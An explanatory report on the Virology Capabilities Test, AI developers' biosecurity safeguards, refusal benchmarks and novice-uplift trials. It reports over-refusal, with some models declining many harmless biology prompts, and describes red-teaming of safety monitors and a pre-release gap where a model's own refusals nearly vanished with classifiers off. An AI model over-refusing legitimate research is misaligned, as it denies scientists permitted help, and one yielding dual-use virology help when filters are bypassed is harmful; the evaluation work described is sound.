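# The Virology Capabilities Test: responses and debate since April 2025

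## What is the Virology Capabilities Test, and what did it find?

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of 322 questions for comparing AI models on laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, built the test with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and UFABC, a university in Brazil. They wanted to know how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could stand in for the experienced colleague a virologist consults when an experiment fails.

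The results became public in April 2025 in a TIME exclusive, Andrew R. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, released the week before the article, scored 43.8%. The team had sent its findings to the major AI developers months earlier, and some had announced safeguards by the time the article appeared.

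Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, explained it to TIME. Donoughe has a Harvard PhD in organismic and evolutionary biology, according to MATS's profile *Seth Donoughe*, and led SecureBio's AI group until 2026. Donoughe's farewell post, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, mentions 16 years as a research biologist. In the same post, Donoughe's colleague Ben Mueller says that SecureBio's AI work began because AI companies wanted help judging what their models could do in biology, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, supported the VCT. Jasper Götting, a virologist by training, joined SecureBio in 2024 to co-lead the test and has since succeeded Donoughe.

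### Why the team tested troubleshooting

Models were already fairly strong on academic biology, Donoughe told Chow, but it was unclear whether they could also give detailed practical help. Such help depends on interpreting images, on details that may not appear in any academic paper, and on advice that senior colleagues pass down in person. Know-how that people learn by practice or from each other, and seldom write down, is called tacit knowledge. According to SecureBio's post introducing the test, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, many traditional benchmarks missed this knowledge because they consisted of exam-style questions about facts, while working scientists spend much of their day dealing with ambiguous results and deciding what to try next.

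Donoughe told TIME that in a typical VCT question, someone has been growing a particular virus in a particular type of cell, under specific conditions, for a certain time. Something has gone wrong, and the questioner describes what they know about it and asks, "Can you tell me what is the most likely problem?" The answer is rarely in a textbook because it depends on the combination of details.

SecureBio chose virology because the field is dual-use, meaning that the methods used in beneficial research could also serve someone who wants to cause harm. A model that rescues a vaccine developer's failed experiment could do the same for a person trying to make a weapon. Donoughe bases this worry on the claim that a fair number of people have tried to make bioweapons, and that one major reason they failed was that they lacked access to the right expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico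 Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Donoughe co-wrote, also lists specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. It cites a 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and a 2018 report from the US National Academies.

Even if missing expertise stopped past attempts, any conclusion about AI depends on whether advice on a screen can replace that expertise. The phrase "one of the major reasons" also implies that there may have been other reasons. The VCT tests only whether the models can give the advice.

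### How virologists wrote the questions

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. TIME's phrase "PhD-level virologists" slightly overstates the entry requirement, which would admit a student partway through a doctorate. The team recruited many of the virologists by cold email, and also generated a lot of interest by talking to dozens in person at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting.

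The contributors submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each one, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. The team also tested questions on non-experts and removed those that the non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

The test covers virology methods with dual-use potential and others closely related to them. It leaves out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that the team judged too hazardous.

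Accounts of the project disagree on how many experts took part. According to SecureBio's post, 68 experts contributed the original 500-odd questions. In *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott write that 57 expert virologists co-developed the test. Neither piece explains the difference. The figures may count different groups, since more than a third of the submitted questions were dropped and some of the 68 experts may have had none left in the final set. This explanation is a guess, but it doesn't affect the test's results.

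### Scoring, and why 22% is not a failing grade

A question can be open-ended or multiple-choice. The published scores come from a multiple-choice version in which the test-taker must pick out all the true statements from a list of four to ten. An answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open models that has used the test.

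In a hypothetical question with five statements, A to E, of which only A and D are true, a test-taker must pick exactly A and D to get the point. Picking only A, or picking A, D and E, earns nothing, even though the test-taker judged four of the five statements correctly in each case.

Random guessing rarely succeeds under this rule. A question with four statements has 2⁴ = 16 possible selections, so a guesser would be right about 1 time in 16. A question with ten statements has 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A guesser would therefore score between about 0.1% and 6% on the whole test, compared with 25% on an ordinary exam with four options and one right answer.

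The rule also turns small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and the judgments are independent. On a question with seven statements, the chance of a perfect answer is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. A model that is right 89% of the time per statement would get about 44%. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because real questions vary in length and errors cluster. But they are close to the published scores, so a model may be able to double an expert's score without knowing nearly twice as much.

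OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the safety document for that release, describes a test in an easier format, with 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio that each have only one correct option. The human average was 40%, compared with 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The difference in format probably explains a good part of this gap, but it may not explain all of it because the two question sets are not identical.

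The conditions were also hard on the human experts. According to Zhang and colleagues, they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. This is a sensible way to measure what one person knows, but virologists don't work this way. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's post recalls taking pictures of cells and gels during a PhD to several colleagues, some of whom had spent up to twenty years on variations of one technique. The experts' 22.1% is therefore a score for specialists working alone, and a laboratory group that discussed the questions might have done better.

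### The first results

The table combines figures from SecureBio's post with a few more from AI Frontiers and Chow. A dash means that none of the three sources gives the figure.

| Model | Accuracy on the whole test | Virologists outscored on matched questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| OpenAI o1 | – | 89% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% |
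| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 67% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | – | 53% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26.9% | – |

(AI Frontiers puts o3 at the 95th percentile, a trivial difference from SecureBio's 94%.)

The two columns measure different things, though news coverage tends to treat them as equivalent. o3's 43.8% is its accuracy on all 322 questions. The virologists' 22.1% is not directly comparable, because each expert answered only a set of questions tailored to their declared specialties.

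The right-hand column corrects for this by comparing the model's score with each virologist's on the questions that virologist had answered. o3 outscored 94% of them. This is the stronger result, because it tests the model against each person in that person's own area of expertise. AI Frontiers adds that the experts had not written or reviewed the questions they answered, which also implies that at least some of the experts came from the pool of contributors. The percentile doesn't show the margin, though, so an expert who lost to o3 by one question counts the same as one who lost by ten.

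SecureBio had not expected to find that models had been ahead of experts for so long. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the results became public. The lead therefore began before the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Chow wrote that "virtually every AI model" outperformed the virologists, even within their own areas of expertise. This is roughly right for the leading models of the day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reported more precisely that all but one frontier model beat the human experts, though it did not name the exception. Chow's phrase is too broad for AI models in general, since according to SecureBio no model released before February 2024 had beaten the median expert. The claim also applies to the typical virologist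 rather than to all of them. GPT-4o did better than only 53% of the experts, and a quarter of them at least matched the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A larger problem is the article's opening claim that models now outperform virologists "in problem-solving in wet labs". A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical material. In this study, the virologists and the models only answered written questions about laboratory work.

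### Consensus and hazard

Trained virologists did badly on questions that other virologists wrote. SecureBio's explanation is that each official answer represents what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem. The scores therefore suggest that individual experts are worse than the team had expected at identifying what their peers agree on, and that models are surprisingly good at it. SecureBio compares this to the wisdom of crowds. A model has absorbed scattered remarks from papers, online forums and patents, so its answer approximates what hundreds of specialists would say collectively.

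This reading also explains how a model trained mostly on text could have tacit knowledge, which is supposed to be unwritten. SecureBio suggests that much of this knowledge is tacit only for the individual. People have written most of it down, but no single person has read all the sources. Donoughe has since gone further, arguing that scientists overestimate both how much they agree with each other and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words.

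The explanation is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it. An expert whose answer differs from the key may be wrong, or may know a different fix that works just as well in their own laboratory, and exact-match scoring marks both answers wrong. SecureBio itself noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, and took them as a sign that expert opinion might stop being a reliable standard.

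The post is more careful about danger than much of the coverage. It states that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", because every technique in it is a standard method that scientists use daily for beneficial research. The link to harm is indirect, since good troubleshooting advice applies to both benign and worrying methods, and a model that excels at the first kind can presumably help with the second. AI Frontiers relies on this inference when it treats the score as a reasonable proxy for an ability that a malicious user could employ just as well. Reflection AI takes a narrower view, that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk but does not directly assess whether a model is willing to help with something harmful, whether the work would succeed in a laboratory, or whether a person would do better with the model's help. Cai, a member of SecureBio's own AI team, adds in the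 talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the test covers only one question and one answer at a time, while a real user could go back and forth for hours.

SecureBio's post also addresses the objection that someone who can describe a failed virology experiment in this much detail already knows a good deal of virology, so the advice may be of little use to anyone else. SecureBio agrees "to some degree", but argues that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can bring a beginner to the stage where the experiment fails and expert help becomes necessary. It adds that VCT questions cover exactly the problems where virologists expect people without experienced guidance to fail. No trial supported this argument in April 2025, but SecureBio said that laboratory studies would follow.

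## How did AI developers and biosecurity experts respond?

AI companies had to decide how to treat the VCT scores before anyone had run such a study. Chow reported how xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had responded by April 2025.

### The first responses

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seemed to have gone furthest. According to Chow, it had published a framework "pledging its intention" to build virology safeguards into future versions of its model, Grok. That wording is too strong. In xAI's draft framework of February 2025, the company listed safeguards that "we may potentially utilize", among them training Grok to decline harmful requests and filtering both questions and answers. (Chow quotes "potentially utilize" further down the article.) The draft also covered only "future models not currently in development", so it promised nothing about the Grok that people were using or any version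 that xAI was already building. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless wrote in its newsletter that xAI had added new safeguards as a result of the paper. xAI may have done more than it had put in writing, but the draft doesn't support the claim.

The draft shows that xAI planned to use the test. xAI listed the VCT first among its benchmarks and gave 15% as an example of a limit that Grok should stay within, but left the real thresholds to a later version. The best model of January 2025 already scored 35.4%, so a leading model could probably have met such a limit only by refusing many of the questions.

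OpenAI told TIME that it had released o3 and o4-mini with new protections against biological misuse. It said that a thousand hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous answers out of a model, had ended with 98.7% of unsafe conversations blocked. According to the system card, the testers flagged 309 unsafe conversations, and OpenAI then simulated how its automatic monitor would have handled them. The monitor missed four, which gives the 98.7% figure.

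This is good evidence that the monitor recognised the kind of conversation the testers had produced, but weaker evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker, who could try something else after being blocked. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not account for this and said that it relied on human monitoring for such cases. The figure also does not measure how many harmless questions the monitor would block, because all 309 conversations were unsafe.

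OpenAI's rules did not require these protections. It rated both models below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, though it described its models as "on the cusp" of that level. Its system card reports results on SecureBio's virology questions but does not name the VCT or present the monitor as a response to it.

Anthropic had included VCT results in recent system cards without proposing specific measures, according to Chow, and Google declined to comment.

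### What the companies did next

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than any of its earlier models had. These protections cover misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Jared Kaplan, then the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that in internal tests, Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had.

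Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its policy requires the higher standard when the company cannot yet show that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, quote Anthropic's reasoning that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had also begun preparing the protections before it had a model that required them.

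Any role for the VCT in this decision is an inference. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude 4 lists "multimodal virology" among many evaluations. This may be the VCT or a similar test, but the summary does not name the VCT.

The stricter standard seems to have changed how the model behaved. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Opus 4 but left Sonnet 4 under the older standard. In *BioTIER*, a SecureBio test of which biology questions models refuse, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) later found that Opus 4 refused just over 90% of hazardous prompts and Sonnet 4 only 28.1%. They attribute this pattern across Anthropic's models to ASL-3.

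In June 2025, OpenAI executives expected the company's models to reach the "High" class soon, Fortune (2025) reported. The first was ChatGPT agent, released in July, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm and had classified it as High as a precaution, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The article also reports that the agent answered four of ten questions correctly on the World-Class Biology benchmark, where o3 had averaged 1.5. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification for the same reason. Here too, the VCT may have added to the concern, but OpenAI did not cite it as a reason.

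xAI's documents have a much clearer link to the VCT. Its August 2025 framework describes filters that screen for a narrow set of weapons-related topics, chosen with help from SecureBio and other organisations. The framework also replaced the earlier example limit on VCT scores with a requirement that Grok answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test xAI had developed with SecureBio. The change was sensible because a model can stay within a limit on what it will answer even as its knowledge grows.

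xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day, reports VCT scores well above the expert baseline and says the company deployed the filters "due to Grok 4's strong dual-use biological capabilities". xAI based that judgment on three biology tests, including the VCT. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) again presents input filters as a response to results that included the VCT. It calls the filters "initial mitigations", although xAI had first reported such filters eight months earlier.

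xAI has since become less specific. xAI's framework of December 2025 kept both the VCT and the 1-in-20 limit. In xAI's framework of June 2026, the section on biological and other weapons names no benchmark and sets no numerical limit, and the company writes only that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks".

Google has its own scale, with an alert threshold below a "Critical Capability Level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Marshall and colleagues report that Google placed Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) above the alert threshold but below the critical level. It also placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the critical level, and took precautionary measures for both. They do not connect these decisions to the VCT.

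### What the experts proposed

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted gated access, in which only verified users get unrestricted help with biology from a model. He told Chow that a researcher in MIT's biology department should be able to ask how to manipulate deadly viruses, but "random people who made an account a second ago" should not. He considered this technically feasible and said it would be reckless for a company not to have good safeguards within six months.

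Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that the risk of an attack depends on how many people have the skills, how many of those people want to use them for harm, and how much damage a weapon could do. They conclude that the risk has grown "by orders of magnitude", because the top programs have produced only a few hundred virologists, while hundreds of millions of people use AI models. They also warn that safeguards take months to build, because a company must define which questions to refuse, write examples to train and test its filters, and install the filters in every product. If it waits for proof of danger before starting, people will be using the model while the company is still building the safeguards.

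The estimate of "orders of magnitude" is hard to accept as it stands because it counts everyone with access to a chatbot as having a virologist's skill, and the VCT did not test whether they do. Gating can still be justified without that estimate. If the restricted topics are narrow and few people have a legitimate need to ask about them, checking who is asking is a small burden, and even a modest reduction in risk could be worth it.

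Gating is hard to do well. Marshall and colleagues, who favour it, point out that users can share credentials or fake an affiliation, and that confirming someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. A disclosure by Anthropic in September 2026 illustrates the last problem. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the company had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, two of which involved researchers seeking help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic said that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat, but that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls".

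According to the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio and its co-authors on the test similarly proposed that public models withhold expert troubleshooting help on the most dual-use methods. Identity checks would let researchers at institutions with proper safety procedures still get that help.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, doubted that companies would do enough voluntarily. He told Chow that the most responsible companies spend time and money on safety while others "don't have to do it", and that every new model should have to be evaluated before release to make sure it could not lead to a pandemic.

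Inglesby also saw large benefits. AI could speed up the development of medicines and vaccines, improve clinical trials and disease detection, and help scientists in countries without much virology expertise study local diseases. Anthropic gives examples from biology more broadly, such as Biomni, which uses Claude to speed up data analysis and automate experiment design.

A vetting system that relies on institutional reputation could exclude the scientists who would gain the most from access. Those Inglesby had in mind may work at small institutions that an American company has never heard of, whereas a scientist at MIT can easily prove an affiliation.

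### Did the safeguards arrive in time?

Hendrycks's six months ended in October 2025. By then Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards in place, OpenAI had activated the safeguards for its "High" class, and xAI had deployed its filters. Whether these were "good safeguards" is hard to judge because Hendrycks had not defined the term and no public test compared the companies.

BioTIER, which SecureBio published in July 2026, provides such a comparison. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

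- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous topics. SecureBio wants developers to remove this material from training data and models to refuse it for practically everyone.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** (149 prompts) covers research with notable potential for misuse, which verified scientists should be able to ask about.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including general ones about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

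The middle tier includes general laboratory methods for working with viruses, so much of what the VCT covers probably belongs there. If so, SecureBio currently holds that verified scientists should have this help but the general public should not.

Between April and July 2026, Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Individual models refused from 5.6% to 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, counting the first two tiers together. Among models available when the deadline passed, Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90%, GPT-5 73.4% and o3 73.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9–12%. On this evidence, Anthropic met the deadline best and Google had the most left to do, although the companies may have changed their safeguards between October 2025 and the tests.

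BioTIER also records only whether a model gives a substantive answer, without checking that the answer is correct or useful, and it leaves out deliberate attempts to get around safeguards. A company that lets everyone ask about the middle tier will score badly even if its filters work as intended, because its policy differs from SecureBio's. This may partly explain why o3 refused 73.1% on BioTIER when OpenAI's monitor caught 98.7% of the conversations in its own exercise. Grok 4.20 answered about a fifth of the hazardous prompts when first tested, above xAI's limit of 1 in 20, but xAI measures that limit on a different set of questions. Several AI companies helped to cover BioTIER's development costs, though Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no part in the design or analysis.

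The same model can also behave differently from month to month. On July 2, 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Hazardous prompts refused, July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

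Gemini's improvement came almost entirely from blocks outside the model, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier, a separate filter that checks requests or answers. Such changes expose a weakness in Inglesby's proposal, because an evaluation before release would catch a model that launches without protection but miss filters that the company loosens two months later.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, published in November 2026, reported that the share of hazardous prompts Grok 4.7 refused had fallen from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99%.

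### The cost to researchers

Claude refuses many harmless prompts as well as hazardous ones. Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% a week later, while its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed. This suggests that many of the earlier refusals had added little protection. Anthropic wrote on November 9 that it had continued to reduce false alarms from its classifiers.

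The objection that safeguards burden legitimate scientists is right about some models. Most of the 52 models in the original study answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest, answered 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated among general questions on sensitive subjects, so virologists would have noticed them more than biologists who work far from dangerous pathogens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards became much stronger in July, and it still answered almost as many harmless prompts as before, which shows that a company can strengthen a weak safeguard without making its model much less useful. The trade-off seems to become severe only for models with the strongest safeguards.

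### One gap found before release

Companies usually protect a model in two layers, by training it to refuse and by adding classifiers around it. SecureBio tested the layers separately in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests in one dangerous class, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests under the same conditions.

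SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that class. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all of them throughout, so the finding does not mean that ordinary users would have got this help. It matters because a company may switch classifiers off for trusted users, as gated access would require, or someone may bypass them, leaving the model's own training as the remaining safeguard.

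The episode is a good example of what Inglesby had asked for, although OpenAI had agreed to the testing voluntarily. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on November 17, after the correction.

### Does any law require such an evaluation?

As of September 2026, no US federal law required AI developers to pass an outside evaluation. Bettelheim and Owens described a system of voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials, and Inglesby was again calling for the government to review the most powerful models. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to AI Today's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires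 large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, but does not require them to pass an outside evaluation. xAI cited the act as a basis for its December 2025 framework.

The European Union comes closer with its AI Act, which has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them for serious risks. The accompanying code of practice, which xAI followed in its June 2026 framework, includes biological weapons among those risks. But the developers remain responsible for the evaluation and do not need a regulator's approval to release a model.

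## Does a high score mean that AI helps novices in the laboratory?

On the VCT, a model receives a question that a virologist has already put into words. A novice, meaning a person with little or no laboratory experience in biology, would have to come up with the question alone, and may leave out the detail that matters or not know what to ask next. A novice may also spend weeks following a bad suggestion that an expert could recognise and discard. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that people often treat scores on expert-written questions like these as predictions of what novices could do.

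Even good advice depends on someone carrying it out. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera argues that biologists learn their trade much as plumbers and surgeons do, by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get pipetting right. Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and its own doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody.

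The example only partly supports Olvera, who blames the failure on the cult's lack of judgment at each step. A good adviser could have supplied some of that judgment. Olvera also credits SecureBio as one of the few groups to test practical knowledge beyond textbooks, but considers it an open question whether the test predicts what people can do. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes benchmarks in general in almost the same words.

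Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with a background in biodefence, asks in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) whether AI lowers the barrier or only makes the written parts of the work "look deceptively easy".

### SecureBio's reply

SecureBio's launch post dealt mainly with how a beginner could get far enough to need expert help. In October 2026, SecureBio scientists answered the objection about hands-on skill in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They argue that critics use the single term “tacit knowledge” for abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years, and they accept that this kind of judgment is a real barrier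 for novices.

They cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year as evidence that people can learn the basics. Most of those students presumably had teachers and a working laboratory, so the numbers are weak evidence that someone could learn alone.

The distinction between skills is more persuasive. Many VCT questions test judgment that takes years to acquire, so a model might supply that judgment while the novice practises the other skills. But Jia and colleagues also say that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills. If so, a high VCT score matters less for that path, because someone following it would seldom need expert help with troubleshooting.

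According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, a US research institute, reject the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier altogether. They cite Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no real scientific training and learned to build a bomb from information on the internet. His case weakens the claim that difficult practical work always requires an apprenticeship. But it is poor evidence about AI, because Breivik did not use it and worked with chemicals rather than living cells.

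### Novices on a computer

Two studies in February 2026 measured uplift, or how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues, a team from Scale AI and SecureBio that included Donoughe, studied tasks done entirely on a computer (in silico). Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and psychology, answered the VCT questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks.

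The novices scored 27.7% on the VCT questions with AI and 5.1% without it, compared with 22.2% for virologists. Those without AI had only the web, so they were likely to do badly on a test built to exclude questions that a web search could answer. Their 5.1% is within the range that random guessing could produce. The novices also had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the virologists. The sample was small, with two participants assigned to each of 60 VCT questions.

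The study also does not address the sceptics' first doubt. Participants received each question already written by an expert and could pass it straight to a model. In a laboratory, they would have had to notice the problem and describe it themselves.

The results support the sceptics' second doubt, about whether novices can recognise a wrong answer. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. OpenAI's o3, which was available to the participants, had scored 43.8% by itself on the full VCT. Across the study's tasks, when novices were completely confident in an answer they had reached with AI, they were right only about 45% of the time.

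AI help made no measurable difference on one long virology design task, where the average score was 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Both groups received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, the step where AI would have helped most.

Their most quoted finding is that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The figure comes from an analysis of participants' writing by language models and other software, not from a survey question. It is the share of cases in which the analysis found no sign of such difficulty. Participants were not asked about safeguards in the questions that guided their reflections, so some may have met a refusal and not mentioned it. The same analysis detected refusals by a language model among 22.1% of the control group,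 who were not supposed to be using one, which suggests that the coding was unreliable.

SecureBio has an interest in showing that scores on its own test matter. But the researchers who ran the sessions had less room for bias because they could not see the answers to unpublished questions and did not learn the results until data collection had ended.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the other study in a wet lab between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, from the Boston area. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The team chose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly for their VCT scores, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

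Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk. Staff gave safety training but no technical guidance, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The figures for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

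| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

AI helped most with cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it. That result deserves some caution because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

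The cell culture results also give some support to SecureBio's view of basic skills. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded, far more than the team had expected for a task that supposedly depends on mentorship.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The main result was four successes with AI and five without, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The gap was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly account for it, but that doesn't prove AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters and also with AI more than doubling them.

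The trial had this problem because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the team tracked. The team had not planned the pooled analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. Together with the step-by-step results, however, it makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

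The trial gives better grounds for ruling out a very large effect, a result that surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

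The forecasts look more accurate as ratios. The predicted rise from 12% to 27% is a factor of 2.25, which the trial's results do not rule out, and the virologists' predicted factor of 1.33 is close to the pooled estimate. The forecasters' clearest mistake was to underestimate how hard the work would be for novices, with or without AI.

After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their estimate. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026.

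Groups with opposing interests helped fund or run the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, which had also supported the VCT, funded it with Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though funders had no authority over the design. Staff from AI companies and from SecureBio, including Donoughe, helped with design and operations. AI companies might prefer to see little uplift, while a large effect would make SecureBio's test look more important. Both sides had little room to influence the result, because the team registered its main measure in advance and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

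### Clumsy hands or wrong advice?

Some of the trial's results fit the sceptics' account well. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as one would expect if people learn manual skills better by watching. Many participants also did not use the models fully. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although about two-thirds of VCT questions include one. But more practice with AI might not have helped, since neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture.

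The models were also at fault. For DNA assembly, participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues found that models frequently got this choice wrong. In their data, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. This 21% success rate among people who had apparently chosen correctly suggests that most of them failed at the bench.

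A later reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), challenged this reading. Many participants had requested several materials, only some of which were correct, so the researchers checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used a wrong combination, including the four already counted as wrong, and four more had the right materials but the wrong method. This left 29 people who could have succeeded, rather than 56, and 12 of those 29 (41%) did.

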